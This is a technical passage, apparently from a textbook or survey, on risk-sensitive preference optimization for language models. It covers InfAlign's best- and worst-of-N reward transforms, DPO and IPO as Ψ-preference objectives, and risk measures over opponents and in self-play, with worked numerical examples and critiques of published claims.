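The response a user sees may be selected from several samples. In best-of-N sampling, the system draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. An attacker who repeats a harmful request N times and keeps the worst answer gets a worst-of-N sample. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains for these cases by maximizing the probability that the selected response beats one selected in the same way from π_ref, minus the KL penalty.

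Like Matrenok and colleagues, they first replace each reward with its quantile v among the reference policy's responses, here counting ties as half. In the running example, C, A and B have quantiles 0.05, 0.35 and 0.8. This calibration removes each prompt's unknown constant and, when rewards are continuous, lets them use the same transform for every prompt.

Let F(v) be the share of the trained policy's responses with quantile at most v. The best of N responses then has the distribution F(v)^N, or v^N if they come from π_ref. The probability that the trained policy wins is

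W = 1 − N ∫ F(v)^N v^(N−1) dv, with v running from 0 to 1.

Differentiating W with respect to the policy's probability at each quantile gives the transformed reward Φ. Its slope is

Φ′(v) = N F(v)^(N−1) × N v^(N−1).

The same calculation for worst-of-N gives

Φ′(v) = N (1 − F(v))^(N−1) × N (1 − v)^(N−1).

The first factor in each product is the weight of a spectral measure, evaluated at the response's rank within the trained policy. For worst-of-N with N = 2, this weight is 2(1 − p), as in the earlier example with the worse of two draws. The second factor is the density of the opponent's selected response at v. Best-of-N training is therefore risk-seeking about rank, and worst-of-N training is risk-averse. For best-of-N with N = 4, when the policy is still close to π_ref, the slope at the 90th percentile is 34 times the slope at the median.

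These exact transforms depend on F, so they change with the policy. The best-of-N objective is concave in the policy and has one solution. The worst-of-N win rate is convex, like the other risk-averse functionals, so a single solution is not guaranteed. Balashankar and colleagues find the exact transforms by iteration in a simplified model, but consider the general iteration impractical for real models. For language models they use fixed exponentials, exp(tv) for positive t and −exp(tv) for negative t, with constant curvature −t. In their calculations for N = 4, t = 10 and t = −10 performed almost as well as the exact transforms.

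The table shows the effect on the running example, again at a KL divergence of 0.098.

| Score | π*(A) | π*(B) | π*(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile v | 0.346 | 0.614 | 0.041 |
| exp(10v), for best-of-4 | 0.317 | 0.620 | 0.063 |
| −exp(−10v), for worst-of-4 | 0.506 | 0.491 | 0.002 |

The plain quantile leaves C at 4.1 per cent because it does not account for the size of the harm. The risk-averse exponential compensates by giving the lowest ranks the most weight.

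Balashankar and colleagues trained PaLM 2 models with PPO and estimated quantiles from 100 reference responses per prompt. A larger PaLM 2 reward model judged the results. The best-of-4 win rate was up to 3 per cent higher than the best competing method's on helpfulness and up to 8 per cent higher on summarizing Reddit posts. On harmlessness, the worst-of-4 win rate was up to 5 per cent higher. Any response that scores below all 100 references gets a quantile of zero, so the method cannot distinguish a poor answer from a rare catastrophic one.

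### When the curvature stops mattering

With the score log v, the Gibbs policy is proportional to π_ref(y) v^(1/β), which is the distribution of a best-of-N response with N = 1 + 1/β, as Matrenok and colleagues note. The logarithm is concave, so this score is risk-averse about rank. The policy still almost always produces a top response when N is large, because β is then small. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the KL divergence of best-of-N from π_ref as log N − (N − 1)/N for continuous rewards, or 0.64 at N = 4.

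Matrenok and colleagues prove a more general result for transforms of the quantile that are strictly increasing and finite at v = 1. When β is small enough, these transforms all have essentially the same optimal policy, after an adjustment to β, because the policy concentrates on the highest quantiles, where any smooth curve with a positive slope is approximately linear. A fixed transform therefore expresses a risk attitude only when the KL penalty is strong enough to keep the policy spread over a range of responses.

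### Transforms estimated during training

Some recent methods re-estimate the transform as the policy changes. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) study rewards that add up a judge model's scores on several criteria, where each score is the log-odds that the response meets the criterion. In their data, meeting a criterion raised the score by 22 on average, so a fixed sigmoid turns most scores into nearly 0 or 1. They clip each score to an interval between typical low and high values in the current group of sampled responses. Among the methods they compared, clipping ranked responses most accurately and gave the best writing score when used as a GRPO reward. The interval changes with the policy, so the trained model is no longer the Gibbs policy for a score chosen in advance.

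For pass/fail rewards, transforming the reward only rescales it, so a non-linear transform has to act on each prompt's success rate p. *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes several training methods this way. Ordinary policy gradients maximize the average of p, and GRPO approximately maximizes the average of 2 arcsin(√p). The curvature of GRPO's function is (1 − 2p)/(2p(1 − p)), so it is risk-averse across prompts with success rates below one half and risk-seeking across those above. The entropic objective with negative θ is risk-seeking among the answers to one prompt, but it is concave in p and therefore risk-averse across prompts.

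Sun and colleagues replace the fixed function of p with weights that depend on where a prompt's success rate lies in the current distribution over all prompts. A prompt's weight can therefore change when the model improves on other prompts, even if its own success rate stays the same. They report a better trade-off between pass@1 and pass@k than GRPO on several reasoning benchmarks.

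## Ψ-preference objectives and risk over opponents

The transforms in the previous section act on a reward fitted to comparisons. Azar and colleagues instead transform the preference probabilities directly. Their objective makes sense even when no reward can explain the comparisons, for example when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also adds a new source of randomness, the opposing response in each comparison.

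### The objective and its solution

Let Ψ be a non-decreasing function of a probability, and let opponents y′ come from a fixed distribution μ. The Ψ-preference objective is

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − β KL(π‖π_ref), with y drawn from π and y′ from μ.

We can average over the opponents first, which gives each response the score

g(y) = E_μ[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))].

The objective is then E_π[g(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref). Since g does not depend on the policy, the standard derivation applies with g in place of r:

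π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/β) / Z.

The implied reward is therefore the average of Ψ over opponents, up to a constant for each prompt.

Setting Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), the logit, recovers DPO. Under Bradley–Terry, the logit of p(y ≻ y′) is r(y) − r(y′), so g(y) is r(y) minus the opponents' average reward. That average is the same for every y and cancels, so the choice of μ has no effect. Setting Ψ(p) = p gives identity preference optimization (IPO), which scores each response by its expected win rate. The table uses the reference policy as μ and sets β = 2.

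| Ψ(p) | Gap in g, B over A | Gap in g, A over C | π*(A) | π*(B) | π*(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit (DPO) | 1 | 4 | 0.426 | 0.562 | 0.012 |
| log p | 0.439 | 3.207 | 0.491 | 0.489 | 0.020 |
| p (IPO) | 0.209 | 0.394 | 0.487 | 0.433 | 0.080 |

IPO stays much closer to the reference policy at the same β, because win rates cannot differ by more than 1. At β = 0.32, IPO's KL divergence matches that of the standard Gibbs policy, and its policy is (0.385, 0.592, 0.022).

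### Near-certain preferences

The logit grows without limit as p approaches 1. Raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31 to the score, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91. This unbounded growth is why DPO overfits to unanimous labels, as discussed earlier, and no value of β prevents that overfitting.

With a bounded Ψ, the KL coefficient still has an effect when one response always beats another. Suppose two responses each have probability 0.5 under both π_ref and μ, and the first always wins. Its expected win rate is 3/4, because half of its opponents are copies of itself, and the other's is 1/4. The IPO policy gives the first response probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.562 at β = 2 and 0.993 at β = 0.1. In a test with three responses and one comparison per pair, Azar and colleagues found that DPO moved to a single response at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to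 the reference policy when β was large.

The bound is a drawback when responses are harmful. C's expected win rate in the running example is 0.062, and most of that comes from ties with itself. If C's reward fell from −3 to −30, its probability under IPO at β = 0.32 would fall only from 2.25 to 2.16 per cent, because a response that already loses almost every comparison can't have a much lower win rate, however bad it is.

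### Training IPO on individual labels

For IPO, the optimality condition for two responses is

β(l(y) − l(y′)) = p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ),

where l is the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) and p(y ≻ μ) is the expected win rate. A dataset contains neither win rate. It records only whether y beat y′, as a label I equal to 1 or 0. Azar and colleagues show that fitting l(y) − l(y′) to I/β by least squares nevertheless has the same solution, provided that y and y′ are independent draws from μ.

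To see why, expand the two squared errors. They differ only in a constant and in the term that multiplies the log-ratios by the target. With the label as target, the average of (l(y) − l(y′)) I is E_μ[l(y)(2p(y ≻ μ) − 1)]. With the difference in win rates as target we get the same expression, because win rates average one half over μ. Using each comparison in both orders then gives the IPO loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l:

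(l(y_w) − l(y_l) − 1/(2β))².

In IPO, each label pulls the difference in log-ratios towards a finite target, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the difference grows. IPO's fitted gaps are a compromise among the pairs. In the example, the comparisons between A and C alone would give a gap in g of 0.482, and those between B and C alone would give 0.493. IPO's gaps for these pairs are 0.394 and 0.603, which differ by 0.209, the gap between B and A.

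If μ leaves out a response that π_ref can produce, the loss does not determine that response's probability. Azar and colleagues give an example with infinitely many solutions.

They also compare the two methods on four responses whose preferences form a cycle. The first beats the second 99 per cent of the time but loses to the third 75 per cent of the time. The fourth beats each of the others 75 per cent of the time. They report that at β = 0.1 IPO favours the fourth response and DPO the first, and attribute DPO's choice to the first response's 99 per cent win rate over the second. If all pairs are equally common, the exact DPO solution cannot favour the first response. A Bradley–Terry fit matches each response's total number of wins, so it ranks responses by average win rate, and the fourth response has the highest. The reported DPO result must have come from the sampled data or the training.

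### What Ψ can and cannot express

A concave Ψ makes the objective risk-averse over opponents. A response that wins 60 per cent of the time against every opponent scores higher than one that wins 90 per cent against half of them and 30 per cent against the rest. The identity is risk-neutral in win probabilities. The logit is concave below one half and convex above it, but under Bradley–Terry it is risk-neutral in rewards. Whether an objective is risk-averse therefore depends on whether we measure outcomes in win probabilities or in logits.

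None of these choices of Ψ expresses an attitude to the policy's own randomness, because Ψ acts inside an average over the policy's responses, and that average is linear in π. With μ fixed, the implied reward gap between two responses is therefore the same at every β. Under risk measures applied to the policy's own rewards, the gap can change with β. For CVaR at α = 0.1, the implied gap of B over A is 0 at β = 2 and 10 at β = 1. For entropic risk at θ = 1, it is 0.99 at β = 2 and 1.58 at β = 0.5. No fixed Ψ can reproduce either functional.

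Ψ can, however, reproduce any fixed transformation of the reward if there is a single opponent. Call its reward r₀. Under Bradley–Terry the logit of p(y ≻ y′) is r(y) − r₀, so setting Ψ(p) = u(logit p) gives the score u(r(y) − r₀). The log-sigmoid transformation is Ψ(p) = log p. The exponential utility corresponds to

Ψ(p) = −(1/θ)((1 − p)/p)^θ,

with the score −exp(−θ(r(y) − r₀))/θ. This has the same form as the entropic score, with r₀ where the entropic score has η*. To obtain the entropic optimum at θ = 1 and β = 2, we would need an opponent with a reward of 1.444, which is the certainty equivalent of the policy that training is supposed to find.

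With several opponents, averaging Ψ over μ generally gives a different curve. PAR's sigmoid reward, averaged over reference responses from the starting model, estimates IPO's score with π_ref as μ. PAR therefore optimizes the IPO objective by reinforcement learning, using preference probabilities from a reward model.

### Replacing the win rate with a risk value

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (May 2026) keeps the win probability as it is and changes the average over opponents. The score of a response becomes

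g(y) = ρ(p(y ≻ y′)), with y′ drawn from μ,

and the optimal policy for a fixed μ is again the Gibbs policy for g. Entropic risk over opponents ranks responses as Ψ(p) = −exp(−θp) does, but the logarithm changes the gaps between them and so the policy. CVaR has no equivalent Ψ, because its threshold differs from response to response.

The framework allows risk in four places: over opponents, over annotators or other groups within a prompt, over prompts, and over sampled pairs. Risk over opponents or over groups within a prompt changes g and therefore the solution. Risk over prompts or pairs affects only how training proceeds, not the solution.

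The next table applies risk over opponents to the running example, with the reference policy as μ and β = 0.32.

| Functional over opponents | g(A) | g(B) | g(C) | π*(A) | π*(B) | π*(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 0.456 | 0.665 | 0.062 | 0.385 | 0.592 | 0.022 |
| Entropic, θ = 10 | 0.349 | 0.580 | 0.023 | 0.368 | 0.606 | 0.027 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.007 | 0.366 | 0.602 | 0.032 |

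Risk aversion about opponents makes the harmful response, C, slightly more likely. Since the strongest opponent, B, makes up more than a quarter of the opponents, the CVaR score depends only on B and equals σ(r(y) − 2). A's score drops considerably as a result. C's score falls very little because it was already close to zero, where the sigmoid is almost flat.

Under Bradley–Terry, a higher reward raises the win probability against every opponent, so any monotone functional of these win probabilities ranks responses as the reward does. Risk over opponents can change a ranking only when preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry, as in the four-response cycle. With all four equally common as opponents, the first response has an average win rate of 0.498 and the third 0.438, but both have a CVaR of 0.25 at α = 0.25, which leaves out the first response's near-certain win over the second.

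Risk measures over annotators can also be applied to win probabilities. Win probabilities are comparable between people without the common reward scale that certainty equivalents over annotators require, but they also limit how much an annotator's objection can lower a response's score. In the earlier example, 10 per cent of annotators strongly disliked response D, and CVaR at α = 0.2 ranked D below E on rewards. The same CVaR applied to win probabilities, with D and E equally common as opponents, ranks D above E, with scores of 0.433 and 0.384.

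When risk applies to both opponents and annotators, the order of the two risk functionals matters. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* says that the two orders agree if one of the functionals is an expectation, but that claim is false in general. Suppose one annotator always prefers y to opponent a and never to opponent b, and a second annotator does the reverse. Then y scores 0.5 if we average over opponents and then take the worst annotator, but 0 if we take the worst annotator for each opponent and then average.

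### Is the expected win rate equivalent to the reward?

The paper also describes a risk-sensitive variant of DPO that draws opponents from π_ref and applies entropic risk over them. As θ goes to zero, the score becomes the expected win rate against π_ref. According to the paper, under Bradley–Terry this win rate is "in the same equivalence class" as the reward, so the method recovers DPO's objective with a squared error in place of the logistic loss.

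Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. In the running example, the reward minus the expected win rate is 0.544 for A, 1.335 for B and −3.062 for C, so the reward and the win rate are not equivalent. Both rank B first and C last, but at β = 2 the win rate gives a policy that produces C 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent under DPO.

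Changing β does not make the claim true. B's lead over A is 0.25 times A's lead over C in reward, but 0.53 times in win rate. Changing β multiplies both gaps in a policy's log-ratios by the same factor, which leaves the ratio between them unchanged, so the two families of policies coincide only in the limits of very large and very small β. The claim is approximately right when all rewards are close together. In that case σ(z) is about 1/2 + z/4, so the win rate is about a quarter of the reward plus a constant, and IPO with coefficient β/4 gives nearly the same policy as DPO with β.

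If there are only two responses and their rewards differ by Δ, their expected win rates differ by σ(Δ) − 1/2 for any μ, which is smaller in magnitude than Δ unless Δ = 0. Calandriello and colleagues reach a matching conclusion for versions of DPO and IPO that sample from the current policy. With two responses, these versions share a solution at the same β only if each response wins half the time.

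### Self-play

So far the opponents have come from a fixed distribution. In the online version of IPO that Calandriello and colleagues propose, both responses in each comparison come from the policy under training. They prove that its solution satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π)/β).

The policy appears on both sides, as it did when risk was over the policy's own responses, but here because the condition describes the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each try to win comparisons while staying near π_ref. At the equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing policy alone. The condition does not come from maximizing the policy's win rate against itself, which is one half for every policy. For DPO under Bradley–Terry, the standard Gibbs policy remains a solution even when responses are sampled from the current policy.

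Self-play also brings the exponential Ψ closer to entropic risk without making the two equal. When opponents come from π, its score is

−(1/θ) exp(−θr(y)) E_π[exp(θr)],

whereas the entropic score has 1/E_π[exp(−θr)] in place of the last factor. By Jensen's inequality the first factor is at least as large as the second, so self-play acts like entropic risk with a smaller KL coefficient. In the example at θ = 1 and β = 2 it leads to (0.396, 0.604, 0.000), compared with (0.433, 0.567, 0.000) for entropic risk.

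With a risk functional over opponents, the game is no longer constant-sum. If a comparison is a fair coin toss between certain victory and certain defeat, both players have a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.5, and the two values do not add up to 1. This could mean training a separate model for each player. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* avoids that by using shift invariance. The second player's payoff there is minus the first player's win probability, so the second player's score for a response y is

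ρ(−p(y′ ≻ y)) = ρ(p(y ≻ y′) − 1) = ρ(p(y ≻ y′)) − 1.

The two players' scores differ by the constant 1, which cancels when we normalize the policy. Both players therefore face the same problem, and if the equilibrium is unique, they have the same policy, so one model can play both sides. We need shift invariance because of how the payoffs are written. If each player's payoff is its own win probability, the game is symmetric for any ρ that both players share.

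In the running example at β = 0.32, the equilibrium policy produces C 2.5 per cent of the time with the expectation, 2.9 per cent with entropic risk at θ = 10 and 3.2 per cent with CVaR at α = 0.25. The slight increase in harmful responses seen with a fixed opponent also occurs in self-play.

The paper proves that the equilibrium is unique and that training converges to it when β is more than twice the maximum, over all policies, of a measure of how strongly ρ distorts the game. This maximum is zero for the expectation but can be very large for entropic risk. At θ = 10 in the running example, it is at least 50 because of policies that almost always answer C, so the theorem would require β above 100, where the policy would hardly move. At the reference policy the measure is only 0.05, which explains why simple iteration settles within a few steps at β = 0.32.

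Estimating ρ from a few sampled opponents adds a bias. With one opponent, an entropic estimate is the win probability against that opponent, so on average it equals the ordinary win rate. The estimate moves closer to the risk-averse value as more opponents are sampled. The paper's algorithm keeps a running estimate of the bias and subtracts it from each gradient. In a simulated game with 15 opponents per update, this correction reduced the remaining squared error from about 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

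### Experiments with language models

The experiments in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with labels for preference and harm. The trained models answered prompts against eight opponents, including the starting model at several sampling temperatures and three small chat models. A response won if a judge model preferred it and a separate cost model rated it safer. The table gives the average win rate, in per cent, over the worst eighth of prompts in four test sets.

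| Functional over opponents in training | Random prompts | Preference and safety labels conflict | Most severe harm | Mildest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 27.1 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 50.8 |
| Entropic, θ = 5 | 30.8 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Entropic, θ = 10 | 37.1 | 40.3 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 36.8 | 37.2 | 56.5 | 49.4 |
| CVaR, α = 0.125 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 56.8 | 48.6 |

Of the four risk-averse models, only the one using entropic risk at θ = 10 did better than the baseline on all four test sets, although the paper presents the results as an advantage across all four. The other three did better on the first two sets and slightly worse on the two sets of harmful prompts. The reported uncertainties, between about 5 and 12 points, are as large as most of the differences.

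The baseline also had less information per update, because it compared each response with one sampled opponent while the risk-averse objectives used eight. A risk functional has no effect with a single opponent. The fairer comparison is with risk-neutral models that also used eight. On random prompts, their win-rate distributions were largely indistinguishable from those of the risk-averse models, so much of the ten-point gain in the first column probably comes from the extra opponents. On the most severe prompts, the risk-averse models still had fewer prompts with low win rates than the eight-opponent baselines, and they gave more consistent answers to the same prompt. Their preference win rates were about the same.

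The risk-averse models also moved slightly further from the starting model, so part of the remaining advantage could come from a weaker effective penalty. The tail in the table consists of the hardest prompts, whereas training applied risk aversion to the opponents within each prompt, and the objective gives hard prompts no extra weight. A test closer to the theory would hold the number of opponents and the KL divergence equal, and compare the models against their strongest opponents on the same prompt.
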